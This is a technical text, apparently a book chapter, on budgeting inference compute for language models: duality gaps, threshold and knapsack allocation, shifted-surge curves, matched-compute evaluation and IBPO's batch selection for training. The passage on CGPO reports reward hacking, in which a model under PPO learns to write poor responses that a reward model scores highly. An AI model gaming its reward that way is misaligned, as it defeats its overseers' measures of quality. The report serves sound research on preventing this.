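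Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, pointed out that many practical problems have no Lagrange multiplier that fits the budget exactly. They interpreted the linear programme as a random choice among allocations with set probabilities, and added that where random choice is acceptable, the problem should be formulated this way from the start. This formulation suits a language model that sets its own compute use, because such a model already draws its responses at random.

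For a large batch, the gap hardly matters. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, proved a bound that does not grow with the number of items. With one shared budget, the gap in the summed objective is at most the non-concavity of a single item, meaning the largest vertical distance between its response curve and the lowest concave curve on or above it. The theorem covers a choice among fixed numbers of samples if a query may leave part of its allowance unused. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most one correct answer for the whole batch, or 0.1 percentage points of accuracy with 1,000 queries.

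The problem can also be solved exactly when the batch is small enough for the gap to matter. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) writes the batch problem as a choice of one compute level per query under a single shared limit, and lists dynamic programming among the ways to solve it. This method goes through the queries in turn and records the best total accuracy for each number of samples used so far. For 200 queries, five levels and 600 samples, it takes about 600,000 steps, which is far less computation than running the model. The hard part is estimating Acc(x, b) for a query the model has not yet attempted.

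### Two ways of answering

Some systems, including IBPO, choose between only two ways of answering, one cheap and one expensive. The margin of a query is the accuracy of the expensive way minus the accuracy of the cheap way. If the expensive way costs d more units on every query, the best choice at price λ is to use it whenever

margin(x) > λ·d

The Lagrange multiplier now only sets a threshold on the margin, so in practice there is no need to search for it. An allocator can sort the queries by margin and use the higher-compute method on those at the top of the list until it reaches the cap or the margins are no longer positive. No other selection can do better, because exchanging a chosen query for one further down the list never increases the total. Every choice uses the same amount of the budget, so a cap of K higher-compute answers never leaves a remainder too small to use, and there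 is no duality gap.

If each query gets either one sample or five, the margins from using five are 0.091, 0.083 and −0.137 for the three queries. With a cap of one five-sample answer, the 0.9 query gets it, although it is the easiest of the three. With a cap of two, the 0.6 query gets one as well. Raising the cap to three changes nothing because the remaining margin is negative, so the shadow price is then zero.

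When queries need different amounts of extra compute, it makes sense to rank them by margin per unit of extra compute. Choosing the best set is then a knapsack problem, which means packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, and following the ranking can miss the best set. Suppose the budget is 10 units, one query has a margin of 0.02 for 1 unit, and another has a margin of 0.10 for 10 units. The first has the higher ratio, but choosing it leaves no room for the second, whose margin is five times as large. A simple safeguard is to compare everything chosen before the budget overflows with the first item that did not fit, and keep whichever has the larger total margin. This always achieves at least half the best possible total, and *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization* (Srivastava and Bullo, 2011) uses it as a building block. The problem fades as the number of items grows. *Optimal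 Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no choices, the loss per item from using a threshold rule tends to zero.

IBPO avoids the complication by capping the share of expensive answers rather than their total length. It meets this constraint exactly even if some expensive answers are much longer than others, but its token use can still vary.

### Queries that need a minimum amount

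Extra votes on a query like the 0.6 one bring gains that start at once and then diminish. A single reasoning response can behave differently, because a model that reaches its token limit before finding an answer has usually gained nothing from the tokens it used. The response curve is then S-shaped, with a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, model the value of t tokens on a query with what they call a shifted-surge function:

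φ(t) = 0 if t < τ

φ(t) = α·(t − τ)·e^(−β(t − τ)) if t ≥ τ

Here τ is the threshold below which tokens bring no benefit, α is the slope just above it, and β controls how quickly returns diminish. The function peaks at τ + 1/β tokens and then declines, to account for the harm that very long reasoning can do.

At price λ, a query above its threshold should keep spending until one more token is worth exactly λ. Writing s for t − τ and differentiating φ gives the condition

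α·e^(−βs)·(1 − βs) = λ

Ordinary algebra cannot isolate s, which appears both inside and outside the exponential. Substituting u = 1 − βs turns the condition into u·eᵘ = λe/α, where e is Euler's number. The Lambert W function is defined as the solution of exactly this kind of equation: W(z) is the number u for which u·eᵘ = z. The best amount above the threshold is therefore

t* = τ + (1/β)·[1 − W(λe/α)]

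When compute is barely penalised, λ and W are close to 0 and t* is close to the peak of the curve. As λ rises towards α, W rises towards 1 and t* falls towards τ.

Giving the query no tokens may be even better. The first τ tokens use budget but bring no return, so the query is worth attempting only if φ(t*) > λt*. Wan and colleagues call skipping queries that don't meet this condition "rational abandonment".

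Two invented queries show how this works. Each has a peak accuracy of 0.9 and reaches it 1,000 tokens after its threshold, so 1/β is 1,000. The threshold is 500 tokens for the short query and 3,200 for the long one. The table treats φ as an accuracy and shows how many tokens each query should get as the price rises.

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Short query | Long query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1,500 | 4,200 | 5,700 |
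| Just below 0.22 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 5,300 |
| Just above 0.22 | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Just below 0.74 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Just above 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The long query's allocation barely changes until the price reaches 0.22, and then it drops from 4,000 tokens to zero. At 4,000 tokens its accuracy is 0.88, or 0.22 per 1,000 tokens, which is the best ratio of any allocation. At any higher price, the total price of the tokens exceeds the accuracy they give, however many are allocated. *Maximizing the Ratio of a Generalized Sigmoid to its Argument* proves that an increasing S-shaped curve always has a single best ratio of this kind. On a graph, this ratio is the slope of the steepest straight line from the origin that still touches the curve.

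Srivastava and Bullo found the same jump in a different setting. A security operator divides working hours among camera feeds, and the chance of judging a feed correctly is an S-shaped function of the time spent on it. The best plan gives each feed either no time or more than some critical amount. If all the curves are identical, some of the feeds share the time equally and the rest get none.

For language models, this means even identical queries should sometimes get unequal treatment. If ten copies of the long query share 20,000 tokens equally, each gets 2,000, which is below the threshold, so every copy fails. Giving 4,000 tokens to any five copies instead produces about 4.4 correct answers. A policy that uses only the query's text cannot distinguish the copies, so it has to choose at random, giving each a 50% chance of 4,000 tokens. This spends 20,000 tokens on average, but the total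 varies from batch to batch. Abandoning queries matters most when tokens are scarce, and Wan and colleagues saw their largest gains over an equal split at the smallest budget they tested.

The method predicts a separate τ for each query but uses the same α and β for all of them. The curves therefore differ only in how far to the right they start, and a rising price removes queries in order of predicted length, longest first. The method has no separate curve for a query that the model would fail at any length, so such a query keeps its tokens unless the predictor expects it to be long.

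### A price that clears the market may not exist

For some budgets, no value of λ makes the queries together use exactly the available tokens. Wan and colleagues state that a unique such value always exists. They argue that t* falls steadily as λ rises, which is true of the formula for t*, but the formula applies only while a query remains worth attempting. For the two queries above, total demand drops from 5,300 tokens to 1,300 at λ = 0.22, so no value of λ produces a total between those figures.

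With 4,500 tokens, the best plan gives 900 to the short query and 3,600 to the long one, for 1.31 expected correct answers. No per-token penalty produces this plan. A search over penalties that keeps the last allocation found to fit the budget would give the short query about 1,300 tokens and leave 3,200 unspent, for 0.88 expected correct answers. The published algorithm uses this search, with an optional final step that adjusts for leftover tokens.

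The size of this loss depends on the batch. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) shows that dividing resources among S-shaped curves is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, but that good approximations are available when there are few constraints. A token budget is a single constraint. If the thresholds all differ, queries drop out one at a time as the price rises, and the search leaves at most one query's allocation unspent, which is a small loss among hundreds of queries. But identical queries all drop out at the same price. With the ten copies and 20,000 tokens, a price search alone would go from ten attempts, which use twice the budget, to none. The system needs a random choice or some other tie-break to attempt five.

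## How to compare methods at equal compute

Generating more text often raises a model's accuracy by itself, so a gain over a single response is weak evidence for the method that produced the text. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model debate MATH500 problems for two rounds. The debate reached 49.3% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for a single sample, but it used about 4,500 tokens per problem, while the single sample used 540. A majority vote with the same number of tokens as the debate scored 54.9%.

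Comparing methods by number of responses can hide the same problem. Yu and colleagues built a response format that holds several trial solutions. Its advantage was nearly 10 points at equal numbers of responses, but disappeared at equal numbers of tokens. A fair test compares methods at equal amounts of compute actually used.

### The unit can change the ranking

The table compares a vote over eight 4,000-token samples with one 32,000-token response, for a model with the size and shape of Llama 3.1 8B. The rows for operations and cached data exclude the 500-token prompt.

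| Unit | Eight samples | One long response |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 8 | 1 |
| Generated tokens | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Input tokens, one request per response | 4,000 | 500 |
| Arithmetic operations | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cached data read (relative) | 1 | 8 |
| Steps that must happen in order | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Price at $0.20 and $1.20 per million input and output tokens | 3.92 cents | 3.85 cents |

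The long response is eight times cheaper by two measures and eight times more expensive by two others.

The row for arithmetic operations uses a formula from *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026). Generating one token when the text already has L tokens takes about

2N + 4 · layers · heads · d · L

operations, where N is the number of parameters in use and d is the size of each attention head. The first term covers multiplication by the parameters. The second covers attention, the step that relates the new token to every earlier one. For this model, attention adds about 13% to the cost of a token at position 4,000 and doubles it at around position 30,000. Operations and tokens therefore give similar answers for short responses and different ones for very long ones.

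A chip also has to move data. For each earlier token the model stores intermediate results in a cache, and it reads the whole cache again for every new token. The total read for one response grows with the square of its length. N samples of length L need reads proportional to N·L², while one response of length N·L needs N²·L², or N times as much. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, combine both costs as

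operations + memory traffic × I

where I is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to move one unit of data. By their estimate, attention costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as the parameter arithmetic once responses exceed 4,096 tokens. This changed which model looked best. Counting operations alone favoured many samples from small models, but with memory traffic included, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer samples was more efficient. The calculation assumes a busy server, where many requests share each read of the parameters.

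Latency is the time between receiving a query and finishing the answer. Samples generated in parallel take about as long as the slowest one. Adaptive stopping is slower, and *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) notes that the turnaround time of adaptive stopping grows in proportion to the number of batches. Latency also depends on the operator. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) describes a trade-off between generation speed and cost per token, so the same method can run faster but cost more on one server than on another.

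Money adds a charge for reading the prompt. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the price of a query as

α₁ · (input tokens) + α₂ · (output tokens)

with α₁ and α₂ set by the provider. In the illustrative price list for September 2026 in Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, an output token costs six times as much as an input token. At that ratio, the 846-token GSM8K prompt from the difficulty-adaptive voting experiments costs as much as the 142-token answer. Forty votes in separate requests then cost nearly twice as much as forty votes from one request that charges for the prompt once.

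Counting the queries that get the expensive treatment is the least reliable measure, because those queries may also need longer answers. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a system that sends 2% of its queries to a model with 25 times the price per token. If all queries were equally long, the bill would be 16.9 times smaller than if every query went to the expensive model. If each query in the 2% uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the bill is only 1.46 times smaller.

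Generated tokens are a sensible main unit for comparing methods that run on the same model and produce responses of similar length. Mirzaei chose them because they depend least on how an operator runs the model, and because they favor the methods that compete with voting. Many of those methods feed the model's output back in as input, which a count of generated tokens omits. Having a model pick the best of its eight samples uses 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per generated token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Including input tokens widened that method's deficit against voting on MATH500 from 14.1 to 16.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. When one method produces much longer responses than another, a comparison should also report operations and latency.

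### The whole voting curve from sixteen samples

Majority voting can use any number of samples, so its performance is a curve of accuracy against compute. Running a separate experiment for every point would take a lot of compute, so Mirzaei generated 16 samples per question once and reused them. To estimate the accuracy and token use of a vote over N samples, a program draws N of the 16 at random without replacement, checks the majority answer and adds up the tokens in those N samples. It repeats this 200 times and averages the results.

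Suppose 9 of a question's 16 samples are right and the other 7 share one wrong answer. One sample drawn at random is right 56% of the time, and a majority vote over three of them is right 60% of the time. There is only one way to draw all 16, so the high-compute end of the curve is estimated from a single vote per question.

The next step is to find the vote that uses as many tokens as the method under test. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, here three times. On MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, this used an average of 2,627 tokens, while a single sample used 536. That total falls between votes of four and six samples, so Mirzaei interpolated linearly between their accuracies to get 73.0%, compared with 66.7% for Self-Refine. A system could achieve the interpolated accuracy in practice by randomly taking either four or six samples for each question.

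Both procedures answer the same 150 questions, so the analysis uses the difference on each question. This removes variation from some questions being harder than others. A paired bootstrap gives the 95% confidence interval. It draws 150 questions from the original 150 with replacement, calculates the average difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

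Running several tests also makes false alarms more likely. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods were equally good. The Holm correction reduces the risk of false alarms by checking the p-values in order from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until one fails.

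### Results for prompting methods

Mirzaei tested seven methods on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In two of the methods, the model writes a single response, in one case after making a plan. The others are Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion (where the model retries after reflecting on what might have gone wrong), debate, and Best-of-N, where the model picks one of its eight samples. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest model, for a total of 36 comparisons.

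In 36 comparisons with voting using the same number of tokens, no method was reliably better, ten were reliably worse, and 26 showed no clear difference. These counts are corrected for multiple comparisons within each pairing of model and benchmark. Correcting across all 36 comparisons leaves two reliable losses, the 14.1-point and 10.1-point deficits in the table of selected MATH500 results.

| Method and model size | Tokens | Accuracy (%) | Vote at same cost (%) | Difference and 95% interval |
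|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response at temperature zero, 3B | 550 | 61.3 | 55.7 | +5.7 (+0.4 to +11.1) |
| Debate, 3B | 4,814 | 64.0 | 66.4 | −2.4 (−7.7 to +2.7) |
| Best-of-N, 3B | 4,391 | 52.0 | 66.1 | −14.1 (−20.0 to −8.4) |
| Best-of-N, 7B | 4,335 | 71.3 | 73.7 | −2.4 (−6.2 to +1.2) |
| Self-Refine, 7B | 2,627 | 66.7 | 73.0 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) |
| Reflexion with forced retries, 7B | 3,206 | 63.3 | 73.5 | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) |

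The top row shows why the correction matters. Its interval excludes zero, but the corrected p-value is 0.204.

All ten losses came from methods in which the model judges or rewrites its own work. Best-of-N tests this especially cleanly, because a program can count the votes among the same eight samples the model chooses from. Counting votes beat the model's own choice by 5.3 to 17.3 points on the two smaller models. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage was at most 2 points and statistically unclear.

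Finding no reliable gain does not show that there is no gain, because the design can usually detect only differences of five or six points. The design also counts any response without a readable answer as wrong, which penalises methods that write one long response and hit the limit of 1,024 tokens per call. When Mirzaei kept only the MATH500 questions that every method had answered, Best-of-N on the largest model went from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. Those questions were easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

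One version of Reflexion retries only when the model labels its answer wrong. The smallest model never did this, so the method produced a single response every time and looked good because it used little compute. An evaluation of a trained allocator needs a similar check on how often it uses each kind of answer, because an allocator that gives every query the compute-heavy kind isn't adapting compute to the query.

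Mirzaei's study builds on the work of Wang, Jain and colleagues, who had already argued for comparisons at equal budgets. They tested seven strategies, including voting, with up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question and 100 questions per dataset. Voting usually matched or beat the alternatives. One exception was the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, where GPT-4 did much better with Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions, than with voting at any budget. GPT-3.5 did worse with Tree of Thoughts than with voting. Wang and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and with only 100 questions per dataset, many of the smaller differences could be noise.

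Neither study tests a model trained to allocate compute. They show that voting is a strong baseline for prompting methods, but not whether training can beat it. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) tests a method that keeps training the model while it answers. This method beat voting by 12.8 points on a measure the paper labels "minority accuracy", even when voting used 1.5 times as many arithmetic operations. However, it learns from the query it is answering, which is a different skill from dividing a budget among queries.

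### What a trained allocator should have to beat

Uniform voting, which gives every query the same number of samples, is the minimum baseline, but how it is set up can make it too easy to beat. Zhai and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose between 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples for each query. These are their results for DeepSeek-V3 on 200 MATH questions, capped at an average of 3.0 samples per query.

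| Method | Accuracy | Realised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform voting | 0.517 | 2.00 |
| Random mixing | 0.534 | 2.98 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.529 | 3.02 |
| Trained classifier | 0.575 | 2.73 |
| Oracle | 0.586 | 3.02 |

Uniform voting used only two samples because three was not an option. This left a third of its budget unused, and the second sample added nothing because a vote of two is no better than one sample. The classifier leads uniform voting by 5.8 points but random mixing by only 4.1, and even 4.1 may overstate its advantage at equal compute. If the random mix was an even split between votes of two and four, as its compute use suggests, then votes of four scored about 0.55. A vote of three is usually about as accurate as a vote of four, so a uniform vote of three would probably have come within about 2.5 points of the classifier.

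Random mixing isolates the value of choosing the right queries. Let A₀ be the accuracy of cheap answers, A₁ the accuracy of expensive ones, and q the share of queries that get an expensive answer. Choosing those queries at random gives an accuracy of

A₀ + q · (A₁ − A₀)

As q goes from 0 to 1, accuracy and average cost together trace a straight line between the two ways of answering. An allocator that uses the same share gets A₀ plus q times the average margin of the queries it chose. Its advantage over random mixing is therefore

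q · (average margin of the chosen queries − average margin of all queries)

The allocator's gain over random allocation is zero if it can't distinguish the queries that benefit from more compute, however good the higher-compute answers are. For the three queries in the earlier examples, taking five samples instead of one changed accuracy by 0.091, 0.083 and −0.137, an average of 0.012. Giving five samples to one query at random results in an overall accuracy of 0.604, compared with 0.630 if they go to the query with the largest improvement. When higher-compute answers vary in length, the comparison should match the number of tokens actually used instead of q.

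Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, applied this test to six commercial routers, which are services that choose a model for each query. None of the 14 configurations they tested beat a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at the same average cost, and the worst was 10.5 points behind. Restricting the random choice to models that each router could use did not change this conclusion. The researchers' own router also failed to beat a random choice on accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 overall, so there was little to gain from choosing well.

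These routers choose between models, while IBPO chooses between short and long answers from one model, but the same comparator applies. Yu and colleagues draw such a line as their "hypothetical efficiency boundary", which runs from the original Llama model to a separately trained model that always gives extended responses.

The choice of endpoints matters because training can improve a model's mathematical ability as well as its allocation of compute. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can have the trained model answer every query with low compute, then every query with high compute, and mix the two sets of answers at random. If the model does better than this mixture when it allocates the same total compute itself, the advantage comes from allocation. The experimenter should also run uniform voting on both the original and trained models, since an operator who has trained a model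 can also use it for voting.

Adaptive stopping is harder to beat than either of these baselines, and testing it on the stored pool takes little compute. A program can shuffle each query's 16 samples, reveal them one by one and apply the stopping rule. Repeating this with different thresholds produces a curve of accuracy against compute. The threshold for the final comparison must be chosen using other queries. This replay gives the correct token count but not the correct latency.

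An oracle that divides the budget using every query's true response curve shows how much methods that decide in advance could improve. If the oracle is barely better than random mixing, even a perfect allocator would gain little on that benchmark.

In practice an experimenter has to estimate the curves, and errors in the estimates make the oracle look too good. Suppose two ways of answering are each right half the time on every query, and the experimenter tries each once. An oracle that picks whichever attempt succeeded will appear 75% accurate, although no real policy can exceed 50%. Zhai and colleagues used 48 responses per question, which is only enough for three separate votes of 16. To correct the bias, the experimenter can choose the allocation with one set of samples and score it with another. Wang, White and colleagues chose their difficulty oracle's models and thresholds on the evaluation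 set, and the oracle was more accurate than the best single model, which they attribute to overfitting.

### Checkpoints and small benchmarks

Training produces checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, and picking the one with the highest test score introduces a similar bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it is. An experimenter should pick the checkpoint using separate validation queries, or decide beforehand to report the last one. Yu and colleagues report their main MATH500 scores from the best checkpoints and show the last ones separately.

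On a small test set, sampling error can also be larger than the difference between methods. Mirzaei's median standard error was 2.6 points with 150 questions, which gives an interval of about ±5 points. If the variance per question were the same on other benchmarks, the interval would be about ±3 points on the 500 problems of MATH500 and ±8 points on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 3,900 questions, and many of the gains from adaptive voting in the earlier experiments were below one point.

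Repeating training with different random seeds measures another kind of uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues report a spread of 0.001 across three seeds, which shows that their classifier trains consistently but not that the ranking would hold on another 200 questions. A trained allocator needs both checks, because a second training run could produce a noticeably different model.

### When training pays for itself

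A matched-compute comparison counts only the cost of answering. Voting has no other cost, but a trained allocator starts with a debt. The number of queries needed to repay it is

break-even queries = training cost ÷ saving per query

Suppose training makes ten passes over 10,000 queries and generates eight 2,500-token responses per query on each pass, for a total of two billion tokens. If the trained model then uses 2,000 fewer tokens per query at the same accuracy, the savings equal the training total after one million queries. The training total should also include the compute used to update the model's parameters, converted into the same unit.

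The saving from training depends on which untrained method the allocator is compared with. If adaptive stopping would already save 1,500 of those 2,000 tokens, training saves only another 500, and the break-even point rises to four million queries. The same calculation works for an allocator that improves accuracy without using fewer tokens. Its saving is the number of extra tokens the best untrained method would need to reach the same accuracy, if that method can reach it.

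A small classifier breaks even after far fewer queries. Zhai and colleagues collected 48 responses to each of 200 questions, or 9,600 responses for each model and benchmark, and then trained the classifier in under a second. If it saved one response per query, it would offset the responses used for training after 9,600 queries. In either case, the operator has to break even before replacing the underlying model, since a new model has different response curves and may need a new allocator.

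## How IBPO trains a model to ration long answers

IBPO trains the language model itself to decide when to write a long answer, whereas the classifier that Zhai and colleagues trained chooses how much compute to use and leaves the language model unchanged. For each batch of training queries, a program selects which ones should get a long answer under the budget, and the model learns to imitate that selection.

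### Two kinds of response

Yu and colleagues sort all possible responses into two groups, regular responses (G₀) and extended responses (G₊). The budget is a cap, q₊, on the share of extended responses:

P(y ∈ G₊) ≤ q₊

Here y is a response, and the probability is taken over both the distribution of queries and the random sampling of responses. The experiments used caps of 25%, 50% and 75%.

In those experiments, a regular response contains one solution. An extended response contains three to eight, written one after another, and ends early if three of them reach the same answer. If no answer appears three times, the model chooses the most plausible solution. An extended response is therefore a small majority vote within a single response.

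Before IBPO can teach a model to ration long responses, the model must be able to write both short and long ones. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,795 examples with one solution and 500 with several. They built the longer examples with a program that joined solutions the model had sampled separately, stopping when one answer had appeared three times or there were eight solutions. They prompted the model to vote on medium and hard problems and to make one attempt at easy ones. This was not enough to teach the model to ration long responses. On MATH500 it averaged 5.74 solutions per response, about the same as a version trained to vote every time.

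Both kinds of response begin with one complete solution. The model then either writes a fixed closing sentence or starts another solution, so it can base that choice on its first attempt as well as the query.

### Choosing responses for a batch

As is usual in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, each training step begins with a program that samples responses to a batch of queries and marks each response right or wrong. IBPO samples eight responses per query at a temperature of 1.0.

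It also measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, or reference model, on each response:

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

where π is the current model and π_ref is the reference. The program rejects a response if this difference exceeds a threshold, which was 1,024 in the experiments. A response of 500 tokens would fail only if the current model gave its tokens, on average, nearly eight times the probability that the reference gave them. The filter probably rejected almost nothing.

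Next, the program estimates the accuracy of each group on each query, r̄(x, G), as the share of that group's samples that are right. The margin is the difference:

Δ(x) = r̄(x, G₊) − r̄(x, G₀)

Every extended response to x gets a score of Δ(x), and every regular response gets −Δ(x), whether or not the response is correct. Correctness is a separate condition on which responses the program may pick.

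An integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, then makes the selection. Let zᵢⱼ be 1 if it picks response j to query i and 0 if it does not. Let sᵢⱼ be the response's score, and let eᵢⱼ be 1 for an extended response and 0 for a regular one. The program maximises

Σ zᵢⱼ · sᵢⱼ

under three conditions:

- It picks at most one response per query.
- Every pick is correct and within the distance threshold.
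- Σ zᵢⱼ · (eᵢⱼ − q₊) ≤ 0, so extended responses make up at most a share q₊ of the picks.

If every query has correct responses of both kinds and one response is selected for each query, the total score is twice the sum of the margins for queries given extended responses, minus a constant. The best selection then follows the threshold rule for two ways of answering and gives extended responses to the queries with the largest positive margins until it reaches the cap.

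The paper's demonstration program computes the cap differently from the equations, multiplying q₊ by the number of responses instead of the number of queries. With eight responses per query, a 25% cap would allow two extended picks per query. Each query has at most one, so the cap would have no effect. The caps did hold during training, so the code used there presumably follows the equations.

### An example with two queries

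Yu and colleagues illustrate the selection with one easy query and one hard query, four responses to each, and a cap of 50%. All four responses to the easy query are right, so the regular and extended groups both have an accuracy of 1 and the margin is 0. On the hard query, one of the two regular responses and both extended responses are right, so the margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An extended response therefore scores 0.5 and a regular one −0.5.

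| Pick for the easy query | Pick for the hard query | Total score | Extended share | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Regular | −0.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Regular | Extended | +0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Extended | Regular | −0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Extended | Extended | +0.5 | 100% | No |

The program picks a regular response for the easy query and an extended one for the hard query. Picking a correct response at random for each query would produce this combination a third of the time. Another third of the time, it would exceed the cap, and the rest of the time it would train the model to answer the hard query with a regular response.

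The easy query's pick adds nothing to the score, but it keeps the extended share within the cap. Without it, the extended response to the hard query would be the only pick, and the extended share would be 100%. Each extended pick requires one regular pick elsewhere in the batch at a cap of 50%, and three at a cap of 25%.

As printed, the optimisation problem also requires a pick for every query. This is impossible if a query has no correct response, or if too many queries have only extended responses that are correct. Elsewhere Yu and colleagues write that each query gets at most one pick. That avoids the problem, but if the cap in the example were 25%, neither query could have an extended pick, and leaving out the hard query would score better than picking its correct regular response. The model would then lose a useful example of a hard query solved with a regular response.

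### Training on the picks

Once the program has made its selection, the model's parameters θ change by an amount proportional to

Σ zᵢⱼ · ∇ log π(yᵢⱼ | xᵢ)

This is the general update from the introduction to reinforcement learning, with a weight of 1 for each picked response and 0 for the rest, so IBPO performs one step of supervised fine-tuning on the picked responses.

IBPO first chooses among a few sampled responses to each query, then trains the model towards those choices. This is easier than directly finding the best parameters under a cap, because changing a parameter affects the model's behaviour on every query, whereas a solver can pick a response to one query without affecting the others, apart from the shared cap. The solver produces a table of target probabilities, with 1 for each picked response. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two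 probability distributions differ, between the model and this table. The gradient of that divergence gives the update above if the table stays fixed during the step. The table depends on the model, since the model wrote the responses, but Yu and colleagues ignore this dependence to avoid differentiating through the solver.

A more common way to limit compute is to subtract a length penalty from the reward:

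reward = correctness − λ · length

The designer then has to find a λ that produces the desired average length, and the right value can change as the model improves. Lagrangian methods adjust λ during training, but the adjustment itself needs tuning. With IBPO, the designer sets a percentage and the solver finds the best selection for each batch. The smallest margin that still qualifies for an extended response plays the role of λ, but the designer doesn't have to choose it.

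This penalty falls to zero whenever the cap has room to spare, as when the cap is 75% and only half the queries have a positive margin. On easy queries that the model always gets right, regular and extended responses both score zero, so the program can select either kind, even though regular responses use less compute. A small fixed penalty for every extended response selected would break these ties in favour of regular responses.

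### Rejection sampling and CGPO

IBPO builds on Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which Xu, Helenowski and colleagues developed at Meta to address a different problem, reward hacking (*The Perfect Blend*, 2024). Language models often train against a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer. Because those predictions are imperfect, a language model can hack the reward by learning to write bad responses that get high scores.

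CGPO adds judges, which are programs or language models that test whether a response meets a fixed requirement. One judge compares a math answer with the known answer, another runs code against tests, and a third detects needless refusals. In the version closest to IBPO, a program samples several responses to a query and discards any that fail a judge or differ too much from the reference model. It then fine-tunes the model for one step on the remaining response with the highest reward-model score. The weight of that step depends on how much better the response scores than a stored baseline answer. If no response remains, the program uses the baseline answer if it meets the requirements and otherwise skips the query.

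The judges matter most where the reward model is easiest to exploit. Xu and colleagues compared one version of CGPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, run without judges. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the starting model solved 51% with no worked examples in the prompt. It solved 0.2% after training with PPO and 57% after training with CGPO. Removing the judges from another version of CGPO also caused a sharp decline on coding tasks.

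Yu and colleagues removed the reward model from CGPO so that their results would not depend on its quality. Without it, CGPO picks a correct response at random for each query. CGPO can evaluate its constraints one response at a time, but checking whether a model uses too many extended responses requires looking at many responses. IBPO therefore has to choose responses for the whole batch together.

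| Method | Responses that the model trains on | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | All correct responses | Nothing |
| CGPO with a reward model | The best-scoring response that passes the judges | Responses to one query |
| CGPO without a reward model | A random correct response | Nothing |
| IBPO | Correct responses with the largest total margin under the cap | Responses across the batch |

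All four methods fine-tune the model on a selection of its own responses. If q₊ is 100% and every correct response gets the same positive score, IBPO picks one correct response per query, as CGPO does without a reward model. Also removing the limit of one response per query turns IBPO into rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

That limit of one correct response per prompt may be valuable in itself. When a model trains on every correct response, easy queries dominate because they produce the most. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 responses to each of 100 prompts. About a third of the prompts were hard, but they produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses that remained. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that check code, rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 51.2 with all correct responses and 67.2 with at most five per prompt.

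### Noise and bias in the margins

Eight responses are too few to measure a margin well. Suppose regular responses to a query are right 50% of the time and extended ones 60%, and the program draws four of each. The true margin is 0.1, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.35. The estimate is positive 48% of the time, zero 26% and negative 26%. A large margin is easier to detect, but many queries will have small ones.

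The cap makes errors in the estimates matter more, because the program gives extended responses to the queries with the highest estimates, and some of those are high by luck. Training averages out part of the error because the model sees many similar queries, and if extended responses really help on one kind, that kind will receive them more often than others. Repeated visits to the same query help less, because if each of the 240 training steps covered 128 queries, the model saw each query fewer than three times. The model's chance of writing an extended response therefore probably rises gradually with the margin rather than jumping at a threshold.

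Another problem is that as the model comes to favour one type of response to a query, it produces less evidence about the other. If it writes an extended response 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that none of its eight responses is extended, which leaves the margin undefined. The demonstration code treats the missing group as having zero accuracy, which favours the type of response the model already gives.

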